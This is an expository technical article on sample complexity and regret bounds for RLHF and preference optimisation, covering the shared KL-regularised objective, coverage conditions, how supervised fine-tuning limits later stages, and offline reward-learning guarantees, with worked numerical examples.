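# Sample complexity and regret bounds for RLHF and preference optimisation

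## The training pipelines and the quantities that bounds measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and finally collect these comparisons from people or from another AI model used in their place. The broader term, preference optimisation, also covers methods that learn from the comparisons without reinforcement learning.

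Comparisons cost money, so theorists use two kinds of bound to study how many a developer needs. A sample complexity bound gives a number of comparisons that is enough to bring the trained model within a chosen distance of the best achievable one. A regret bound limits the total quality lost while the model is still learning. Both come from older work on duelling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one won. Both apply to a simplified version of training.

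A policy is the language model seen as a rule that maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The reference policy is the model at the start of preference training. Each comparison is one label recording which of two responses to a prompt the labeller preferred.

### Four pipelines

All four pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to minimise the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy π gives to the written response y after the prompt x. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning to imitate an expert. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy for later training.

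After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the classic pipeline trains a reward model, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number, and then runs reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this pipeline to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For each of another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine sampled responses, and the team trained the reward model to predict the labellers' choices. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy generated a response, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted probability towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. One can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat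 the process, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the SFT models.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference policy, asks people to label them, and fits the policy to the labels with a single classification loss. Many developers skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses.

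DPO doesn't require a fixed dataset, though, and a third pipeline repeats it on fresh samples. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, a labeller (often an AI model, because people are slow and expensive) marks the better one, and a DPO update produces the policy that generates the next batch. Versions differ in ways that affect the proofs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm in which each update uses only the newest batch. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes an online DPO that adds one pair per round to a growing dataset and refits on all of it, and an iterative DPO that collects large batches and updates less often. Some developers also reset the reference policy to the previous round's model. *Iterative Preference Learning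 from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) keeps the reference fixed and points out that resetting it changes the goal, because each policy stays close to the last but the changes add up until the reward dominates the penalty.

Online RLHF, the last of the four, keeps a separate reward model and refits it as labels arrive. Xiong and colleagues start from whatever comparisons already exist. In each round they

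- refit the reward model to all the labels so far;
- compute the policy that is best for that reward model under the penalty;
- collect a new batch in which one response comes from this policy and the other from a second policy, chosen to make the comparison informative.

If the existing data are diverse enough, the reference policy can serve as the second policy. Commercial practice was already close to this. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the loop weekly, and that the Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in its training data throughout.

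### The shared objective

To get from labels to quality, theorists and developers alike mostly use the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that y₁ beats y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which would correspond to a reward gap of about 1.6 if every pair had the same gap.

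Two consequences of the Bradley–Terry model recur throughout the proofs. First, labels give information only about differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress this point in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Second, a label carries little information when one response is much more likely to win. Other things equal, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one response wins, and this is about 38 times smaller at a reward gap of 5 than at a gap of 0. Many bounds therefore include a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

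Maximising a fitted reward alone tends to push the policy towards responses on which the reward model is wrong. So developers subtract a penalty, and the result is the KL-regularised objective:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ seldom gives. The KL weight β sets how strongly the objective pulls π back towards π₀. Kim and colleagues write γ for β, and Xiong and colleagues write η. Many papers instead use η for 1/β, so in those papers a bound that grows with η grows as the pull weakens.

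This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, π\* is the optimum. Any other policy π has a value of J below the optimum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts.

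For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. The optimal policy then picks B with probability 0.23 when β = 1, 0.86 when β = 0.25 and 0.9996 when β = 0.1.

The DPO loss follows in one more step. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the rearranged formula for r into the Bradley–Terry model. That model needs only a difference of rewards, and log Z(x), which is very expensive to compute for a language model, is the same for both responses, so it drops out. Write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. The loss for one comparison is then

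−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

Minimising the average DPO loss is maximum likelihood estimation with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. In the toy case with β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of B by 2.32 and that of A by 0.853, and log(2.32/0.853) is 1, the true reward gap. DPO and the reward-model pipelines therefore target the same optimal policy, but they can produce different policies when data are limited or when the available policies or rewards are too restricted.

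### One prompt, one response

Theorists usually simplify RLHF to a contextual bandit instead of modelling text token by token. A prompt (the context) arrives, the policy picks one complete response (the action), the response earns a reward, and the episode ends. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this setting and treats it as the one-step case of a Markov decision process, in which actions lead to new states.

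Treating a whole response as a single action is a reasonable simplification for single-turn training. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning stage as a "bandit environment". Adding a token to a text has a predictable result, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. The simplification leaves out conversation and tool use, where a user or a program responds between the model's steps.

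If each response counts as one action, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 actions of 100 tokens, and a bound proportional to that number would be useless. Theorists therefore assume structure. Zhu and colleagues take the reward to be linear in d known features of the prompt and response, which leaves only d numbers to estimate. In a language model, such features could come from the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Huang and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, allow any finite class of policies. Their bounds depend on the logarithm of its size, so a million candidate policies contribute a factor of about 14. Others use the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner that picks its own data can keep finding rewards that its earlier data didn't predict, given a class of possible reward functions.

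### The quantities in the theorems

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that suffices for an algorithm to return, with high probability, a policy within ε of the best achievable value. If a theorem limits the shortfall to √(50/n) after n comparisons, then 5,000 comparisons suffice for ε = 0.1 and 500,000 for ε = 0.01.

Two theorems with the same ε can bound quite different quantities, because authors measure value differently. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measure expected reward without the penalty. Xie and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues measure J, which includes the penalty. Kim and colleagues mainly measure how far the trained policy is from π\*. In the toy case with β = 1, π\* maximises J, yet its expected reward is 0.23, while always answering B would earn 1.

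Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls over T rounds of online learning. If the policies in four successive rounds fall short by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the regret is 1.1 and the average shortfall is 0.275. Preference learning uses two responses per round, possibly from two policies, so it matters which policy's shortfalls are counted. Xiong and colleagues count only the main policy's, so they can choose the second policy purely for what its responses reveal.

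Coverage is how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the responses that a good policy would produce. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coefficient, the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over responses drawn from π. A policy identical to the reference policy scores 1, and higher numbers mean worse coverage. In the toy case, the policy that always answers B has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10, and the policy that always answers C has one of 1,000. (A finer description, the coverage profile, records how often such a ratio exceeds each threshold.)

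If 1,000 pairs are sampled from the reference policy, B appears about 200 times among the 2,000 responses and C about twice. If C is compared with A both times, it has a one-in-four chance of winning both comparisons by luck, which would make it look like the best response. An algorithm that trusts the fitted reward will then choose C. A guarantee for such an algorithm requires data that cover every policy it might end up with, and the required sample size grows with the worst coefficient, here 1,000.

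Single-policy concentrability is a milder condition that requires the data to cover only the policy one wants to compete with. If that policy always answers B, the coefficient is 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons required is the coefficient divided by ε². At ε = 0.1, this is 1,000 comparisons, against 100,000 for an algorithm that needs every policy covered. Algorithms usually achieve the smaller number through pessimism, which means acting on the lowest reward consistent with the data. A response that appeared only twice therefore gets a low score, however well it did.

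A learner that collects its own data can partly overcome gaps in the reference policy's coverage. For this setting, Xie and colleagues use coverability, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all the candidate policies. If the candidates are "always A", "always B" and "always C", uniform sampling covers each with a coefficient of 3.

Realisability is the assumption that the true reward, or the optimal policy, lies in the class from which the algorithm chooses. Suppose A and B have the same length, and the algorithm considers only rewards that depend on length. Every reward in the class then predicts a 50% chance that B beats A, although the true probability is 73%, and more comparisons do not reduce the error. For DPO, the assumption is that the policy class contains π\*, which is equivalent by the rearranged formula. Kim and colleagues note that their results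 still hold when realisability fails, but with an extra additive error. Bradley–Terry is also an assumption of this kind, since no reward function can reproduce the preferences of labellers who usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### From regret to a number of comparisons

A regret bound implies a sample complexity. If the regret after T rounds is R(T), the average shortfall per round is R(T)/T, and the best of the T policies does at least as well as the average. Xie and colleagues use this step in their proof. The developer therefore needs enough rounds to make R(T)/T at most ε. The developer must still find the best policy, and Xie and colleagues propose using validation data for this. Returning the policy from a randomly chosen round avoids the search, and the guarantee then holds on average over the random choice.

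If the regret is √T, the average regret per round is 1/√T, which is at most ε when T is at least 1/ε². That means 100 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01. If the regret is log T, the condition becomes (log T)/T ≤ ε, which takes 36 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 648 for ε = 0.01, or 1/ε times a logarithmic factor. With one comparison per round, these are also the numbers of comparisons. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires 100 times as much data under √T regret and 18 times as much under log T regret.

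Constants can reverse this comparison. If the logarithmic bound is 100 log T and the square-root bound remains √T, the logarithmic bound requires about 9,100 comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 117,000 at ε = 0.01, far more than the square-root bound requires in either case. The logarithmic bound is eventually better as ε shrinks, but this may happen only at a precision finer than any developer cares about.

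The conversion also works in only one direction, because an algorithm can have excellent sample complexity and still use its comparisons on terrible responses. Suppose it explores for N rounds, losing up to 1 in each, and then settles on a policy that loses 1/√N per round. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the best choice of N is about 6,300, and the total regret can reach about 19,000. A √T bound would limit it to 1,000. The difference hardly matters to a developer who pays contractors to label samples in private, but it does matter when the responses being compared go to users.

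### Comparisons, prompts, responses and compute

Most theorists count only comparisons, but the same dataset can contain very different numbers of prompts, responses and comparisons. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts with four to nine responses each, so labellers saw between 132,000 and 297,000 responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the same data yield between 198,000 and almost 1.2 million comparisons.

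Those comparisons are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. Zhu and colleagues handle rankings explicitly, and in their theorem n is the number of ranked prompts. Using the number of pairs instead would give a much smaller error bound than the theorem supports.

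The reinforcement learning stage samples responses throughout but adds no comparisons, so bounds that count only comparisons leave out its computation. Xiong and colleagues assume an oracle that returns the exact KL-optimal policy for any reward, and leave the practical approximation for separate treatment. Xie and colleagues likewise prove their guarantee for the exact minimiser of a non-convex loss, which they expect to become harder to minimise as β shrinks. Batching also changes the amount of computation. Collecting 10,000 comparisons one at a time requires 20,000 responses and 10,000 policy updates, whereas batches of 1,000 require the same number of responses but only ten updates. Comparison counts also exclude the roughly 13,000 demonstration prompts used in InstructGPT's SFT stage.

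Each pipeline thus has a theoretical stand-in that keeps the flow of comparisons and idealises most of the rest.

| Training pipeline | Learning problem that theorists study in its place | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | Offline contextual bandit: fit a reward to fixed comparisons, then take the exact optimum | Sample complexity under a coverage condition |
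| SFT, then DPO on a fixed dataset | Offline maximum likelihood over a policy class that contains the optimum | Sample complexity under a coverage condition |
| Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples | Batched contextual bandit in which the current policy generates the data | Total comparisons over all rounds |
| Online RLHF with a refitted reward model | Online KL-regularised contextual bandit with comparison feedback | Regret over T rounds, or the sample complexity it implies |

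## How supervised fine-tuning limits the stages that follow

The responses that labellers compare usually come from the SFT model or from a policy trained from it. If the SFT model almost never gives a particular good response, labellers almost never see it, and their labels on other responses provide no direct evidence that it is better.

### A response with probability 1 in 10,000

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1, and the SFT model gives the good one with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that it appears at least once in 16 samples is 1 − 0.9999^16, or 0.16%. It takes about 6,900 samples to have a 50% chance of seeing it, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

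Online DPO starts from this model and samples two responses per round. Until the good response appears, both responses in every pair are identical, so the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy and the labels carry no information. After 1,000 rounds, there is an 82% chance that the good response has never appeared. Discarding identical pairs would save the labelling fee in this example, but in a real language model the other 99.99% of the probability is spread over many different bad texts, and comparing those costs as much as comparing good ones.

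It is tempting to blame the KL penalty for holding the policy near the SFT model, but the penalty isn't the obstacle here. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write out when a rare response overtakes a common one. Under the optimal policy, the log-odds of the two responses equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. The good response starts at −9.2, so with a reward gap of 1 it becomes the likelier response once β is below about 0.109. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives it with probability 0.69. The learner fails to get there because it has never seen the response. (At β = 1 the optimal policy gives it with probability 0.0003, so there is very little to miss.)

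Xie and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition. With two responses and any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO stays at least 1/8 below the best value of J in every round up to ½·exp(1/(8β)), with a probability that does not shrink as β does. The formula gives only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but 259 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01, so the delay is long only when the pull towards the reference policy is weak. This is also a worst case, since the proof picks a reference policy that makes the good response rare. The same argument covers offline DPO and DPO in large batches. Xie and colleagues propose a variant, XPO, that adds an exploration bonus to avoid the problem.

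### What cleverer exploration still has to pay

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in general a better algorithm could not find the rare response without all that sampling. This holds even though the learner can sample from any policy in a class defined by d features, including policies far from the reference, and can choose which responses to have scored. The theorem's coverage coefficient is the largest value of π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over all prompts and responses, which is stricter than the average described earlier. Since π\* reweights π₀ by exp(r/β) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this coefficient is at most exp(1/β).

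By the theorem, if d is at least 1/β³, a learner that has fewer than an eighth of all possible responses scored must draw at least on the order of the smaller of the coverage coefficient and exp(1/(2β)) samples. Having an eighth or more scored is infeasible for text.

The proof uses a problem with a single prompt and only one rewarded response. The reference policy gives that response a tiny probability, and another policy in the class produces it often only if its d parameters point in almost exactly the right direction. The learner can either guess directions, which takes a number of guesses that grows exponentially with d, or sample from the reference policy until the response appears. If β = 0.05 and the reference policy gives the response a probability of 1 in 10,000, the coefficient is about 10,000 and the bound is about 10,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

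Foster and colleagues state the theorem for numerical rewards, but it also applies to comparisons. A learner that sees both responses' rewards can simulate a Bradley–Terry label, so a learner that sees only labels has less information.

The bound counts samples from the model, which are much cheaper than human labels. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that uses more samples to reduce the number of labels. It draws many responses from the reference policy and requests feedback only on pairs whose features differ enough from those of the pairs it already has. The number of samples still depends on coverage, but the amount of feedback does not. A developer with a weak SFT model therefore needs more comparisons under ordinary online DPO, and more computation under a method like SpannerSampling. The guarantee for SpannerSampling is proved only for policies that are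 linear in fixed features, and nobody has shown how to get the same result for a full transformer.

A second impossibility result from the same work is no longer supported. Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm that explores only with policies from the class, as DPO and XPO do, can be efficient in both feedback and running time. The proof assumes that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, even for randomised algorithms. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this. The bound on samples does not depend on that assumption and still holds.

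### Small differences per token

An SFT model can make a good response very rare even when it gives every token a high probability. Suppose a good policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.99, and the SFT model gives each 0.9. The ratio is only 1.1 per token, but over the whole response it is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. The good policy produces this response 37% of the time, and the SFT model about once in 38,000 samples. At 200 tokens the ratio is about 190 million.

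This example is probably too pessimistic for ordinary text. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that most tokens are almost determined by the ones before them, and only a few are hard to predict. If the two policies differ on just 10 of the 100 tokens, the ratio falls to 2.6. The example is more realistic for a long proof or program with many real decisions. Foster and colleagues note that a ratio of at most 2 per token can become 2^H over H tokens. They also describe an algorithm that restarts generation from the middle of a response, so that the amount of sampling it needs depends on the per-token ratio instead. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to have the same token-by-token linear form as the policies being fitted.

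### The coverage profile

A coefficient based on the largest ratio has an obvious weakness. One neglected response can make it enormous, even if a good policy would hardly ever give that response. Chen and colleagues therefore use the coverage profile,

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N ],

where π̂ is the trained model, π is the policy it should cover, and the response y comes from π. For SFT, π stands for the people who wrote the demonstrations. If Cov_100 is 0.05, then 5% of the responses the writers would give are at least 100 times rarer under the model. Lower values are better.

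The scale N corresponds to a sampling budget. Best-of-K sampling draws K responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that for tasks with right and wrong answers, this works when K is on the order of N. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) give the condition explicitly: if Cov_N is at most 1/2, then 2N·log(1/ε) samples bring the expected reward to within Cov_N + ε of π's expected reward. At N = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 samples.

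For a single prompt, suppose we keep each of the model's samples with probability π(y|x)/(N·π̂(y|x)), capped at 1. Each sample then has at least a 1/(2N) chance of being kept, so the chance of keeping none of 2N·log(1/ε) samples is at most ε. The average reward of a kept sample is at most Cov_N below that of a response from π. Best-of-K picks the highest-reward response from all the samples, so it does at least as well.

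In the worst case, a budget of about N is also necessary. But best-of-K uses the true reward, which preference training has to estimate. Chen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is also thought to need some form of coverage, but that this is less well understood.

### Why a lower loss can come with worse coverage

SFT minimises cross-entropy, which is, up to a constant, the average of the log ratio whose tail the coverage profile describes. A model can therefore have a good average but a bad tail. A comparison of two models on ten prompts can illustrate this, where each prompt has one right answer that the demonstrations always give.

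| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.25 on every prompt | 1 on nine prompts, 0.0001 on the tenth |
| Cross-entropy | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Right in a single sample | 25% | 90% |
| Right at least once in 16 samples | 99% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and is better to use as it stands, but Model A is better to train further. On every prompt, 37.5% of Model A's pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, so labellers can teach it something on each prompt. Model B produces such a pair only about once in 5,000 attempts on the tenth prompt.

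Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and found that the KL divergence from the data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted best-of-K success about equally well for small K, but coverage predicted it better for large K.

In general, Cov_N ≤ KL/log(N/e), but this bound is of little use for long responses. A KL divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and guaranteeing that Cov_N is at most 0.1 would then require N above 10^43. In the graph task, coverage was far better than the bound guarantees and did not worsen with length.

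### What is proved about SFT itself

SFT also has a sample complexity, counted in demonstrations. Theorists call SFT behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* with the logarithmic loss that language models use. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and belongs to a finite policy class Π, then after n demonstrations the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about R·log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total reward for a response.

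The length of the response does not appear in the new bound. The older analysis has an extra factor of H, the number of steps, because an early mistake can lead the learner into situations that the expert never demonstrated. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and a target shortfall of 0.01, the new bound requires about 1,400 demonstrations, ignoring constants, while the older one requires 700,000 for responses of 500 tokens. Foster, Block and Misra found shortfalls that did not grow with length in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and somewhat messier results for text generation.

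People who write demonstrations answer differently from one another, so assuming a deterministic expert is optimistic. For experts whose answers vary, Foster, Block and Misra prove bounds that depend on the variance. They also show that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the answer length if the total reward can grow with length.

This kind of guarantee is relative to the demonstrators, who may themselves perform poorly. It also concerns average reward, so a model within 0.01 of the demonstrators could still miss 1% of their responses altogether. Chen and colleagues address coverage directly, proving that maximum likelihood over a finite class Π reduces Cov_N to about log|Π|/n, again without a factor for length. This result also assumes realisability and applies to the exact maximiser of the likelihood. For ordinary one-pass stochastic gradient descent, they construct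 a linear model in which the number of examples must grow with length. Normalising the gradients removes this dependence.

A model can satisfy the coverage theorem and still miss very rare responses. Suppose the writers give some kind of response once in 10,000 times, and the dataset has 5,000 demonstrations. That kind of response has a 61% chance of never appearing in the dataset, in which case maximum likelihood may give it a probability of zero. If it does, the KL divergence is infinite, but Cov_N is at most 0.0001 for every N. This is excellent coverage by the theorem's standard, but the model is useless to a developer who wants preference training to find that kind of response.

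### Fine-tuning for coverage

TailSFT, which Malladi and colleagues released in August 2026, modifies SFT to prepare the model for the next stage. Before SFT begins, the developer records the loss of each demonstration under the initial model. At each step, the algorithm skips a chosen fraction of the demonstrations in the batch, those whose loss per token has fallen most from its initial value, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the rest. Training therefore shifts towards responses that the model has not yet learned to give.

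The accompanying theorem covers a simplified rule that stops training on a response once its probability reaches b times its initial value. The target is the initial model restricted to correct responses, with their relative frequencies unchanged. For the best choice of b, coverage is at least as good as under standard SFT or any rule that stops at one fixed probability, and it can be strictly better. Matching standard SFT is trivial, because the rule never stops training when b is large enough. The theorem does not show how to find the best b.

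Malladi and colleagues first tested filtering on a synthetic task in which each prompt is a graph with eight valid paths from a start to a goal. Pretraining taught a small model to produce any valid path, and the SFT data favoured one of the eight. Standard SFT had the lowest cross-entropy and was right most often with a single sample, but TailSFT and two simpler filters were far more likely to be right at least once in eight samples. TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters on this task because every prompt offers the same possible improvement, so comparing with the initial model only adds noise.

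The main experiments tested OLMo-3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 18 combinations of training data and benchmark in mathematics and programming. TailSFT raised pass@16, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 samples, in 15 of the 18. The largest gain, from 24.2% to 41.0%, was on a test of predicting a program's output. On competition problems from AIME, pass@16 rose from 15.2% to 18.3%. It did not improve on OMEGA-500, another mathematics benchmark (32.8% against 32.6%), and it fell in two programming combinations, in one of them by 2.7 points. Results for a single sample, or pass@1, were mixed.

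The team then trained some of these models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In all five matched comparisons, the model that started from TailSFT ended with the higher pass@1, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. The effect was clearest on the programming benchmark MBPP+, where TailSFT was behind in pass@1 after SFT on one dataset (51.4% against 53.0%) but ahead after GRPO (73.5% against 69.6%). This is good evidence that the SFT model with the best scores need not be the best one to train further, although all five comparisons used the same base model.

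However, the second stage used checkable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, rather than preference comparisons. If every sampled answer is wrong, a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Preference training can still learn which of two poor answers is better, because a comparison always has a winner, and perhaps gradually learn to produce good ones. Coverage may therefore matter less for preference training than these results suggest.

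### Putting the two stages together

None of these theorems bounds the total number of demonstrations and comparisons needed. One could try to chain them, using the maximum likelihood result to get an SFT model with good coverage and then applying a preference-learning bound that assumes such coverage, but the two steps may define coverage differently. The SFT result allows the ratio to be unbounded on a small share of responses, while a bound based on the largest ratio requires it to be bounded on every response.

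Some work combines the stages in simpler settings. *Demonstration-regularized RL* (Tiapkin et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards a policy cloned from demonstrations. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi credit this method with fast rates in linear problems and small tabular ones, but note that it isn't efficient when there are many possible actions, as in text generation.

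Most analyses of preference training take the reference policy as given, which hides part of the harm from a poor SFT model. J depends on the reference policy, so a worse one also lowers the best achievable J. In the earlier example with two responses, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.1, the best possible J is 0.12 if the SFT model gives the good response with probability 1 in 10,000, and 0.77 if it does so with probability 1 in 10. An algorithm can have zero regret in both cases, because regret is measured against the best possible J.

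A developer also cannot use a bound that starts from a fixed reference policy to decide when to pay for another demonstration instead of more comparisons. Online DPO would need about 5,000 pairs, on average, before the 1-in-10,000 response appeared in one of them, while a person who already knows the good response could write it down as a demonstration. Li and Liu make the related point that SFT can teach behaviour that the base model rarely or never produces, if someone can supply the examples.

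## Guarantees for training on a fixed set of comparisons

In the offline setting, a developer has a reference policy and a set of labelled pairs, and collects no more labels. It covers the classic RLHF pipeline, whose reinforcement learning stage adds no labels, and DPO on a fixed dataset.

### How well comparisons determine a reward

Zhu and colleagues start with the reward model. They write their linear reward as θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists the d features and θ holds their weights. The feature vector has length at most L and the weight vector has length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. The learner picks the weights θ̂ that make the n observed labels most likely. With probability at least 1 − δ,

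√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ).

Here Σ, the data covariance, is the average of u·uᵀ over all the pairs, where u is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The left side equals the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. C is an unspecified constant, and γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)) is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest possible reward gap. (The lemma as printed has LB in the exponents, but its proof gives 2LB.) If the pairs leave some direction in feature space untested, the bound needs a small correction term.

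The proof compares the gradient of the loss with its curvature. At the true weights, the gradient is an average of n independent labelling errors with mean zero, so its size is about √(d/n). The loss has curvature at least γ in every direction along which the compared pairs differ. The minimum is therefore within about √(d/n)/γ of the true weights.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error, but the range of rewards matters far more. For the 4,096 features in the last layer of Llama 7B, with C = 1, δ ignored and a target error of 0.1, the bound requires 37 million comparisons if LB = 1 and 1.3 billion if LB = 2. These numbers are so large mostly because the proof treats every pair as if it had the largest possible reward gap. If the two responses in every pair were almost equally likely to be preferred, ordinary large-sample statistics would give a squared error of about 4d/n,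 and 1.6 million comparisons would be enough.

Zhu and colleagues also studied splitting rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did. The fitted reward still converges to the true reward, but fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples. In simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, fitting the whole ranking gave a smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine.

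Reward models in practice are fine-tuned networks, not weighted sums of frozen features. For non-linear rewards, the original analysis leaves an error term that does not shrink as the number of labels grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, removed this term and recovered an error of order √(d/n) for smooth non-linear rewards. But d now counts every parameter of the network, and the theorem requires the comparisons to test every direction in parameter space. Since n comparisons can test at most n directions, a reward model with 7 billion parameters would need at least 7 billion comparisons for the theorem to apply.

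*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound that uses the number of candidate reward functions, N, instead of the number of parameters. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the squared errors in the reward gaps, summed over the dataset, are at most a constant times log(N/δ). (The paper gives the constant as 2e, but the last step of the proof requires squaring it, which gives about 30.) With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, about 50,000 comparisons bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.1. For a fine grid over d weights, log N is itself proportional to d, so the bound still grows with the number of parameters.

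### An accurate reward and a bad policy

These bounds limit the average error on the pairs in the dataset. The developer then trains a policy to score highly, and the responses it produces most often may be ones that the dataset barely covers. Zhu and colleagues built a small example in which this approach fails badly. It has one prompt with four responses, and the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

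| Response | Features | True reward | Typical fitted reward after one unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset has n − 1 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, and one between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is much worse than response 3, but under the Bradley–Terry model it has a 27% chance of winning their comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood pushes the weight of the first feature as high as the limit B = 2 allows, because the other comparisons give no information about that weight.

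With n = 1,000, the fitted reward is still accurate on average. Its root-mean-square error over the dataset is about 0.1, because 999 of the 1,000 gaps are nearly right. Yet the policy that maximises it always gives response 1 and earns −0.9, when response 4 would have earned 0.1. Further comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do nothing to help. The chance of this failure therefore stays at 27% however large the dataset grows, and the expected shortfall never drops below 0.27. (The theorem itself claims only a safe 0.1.)

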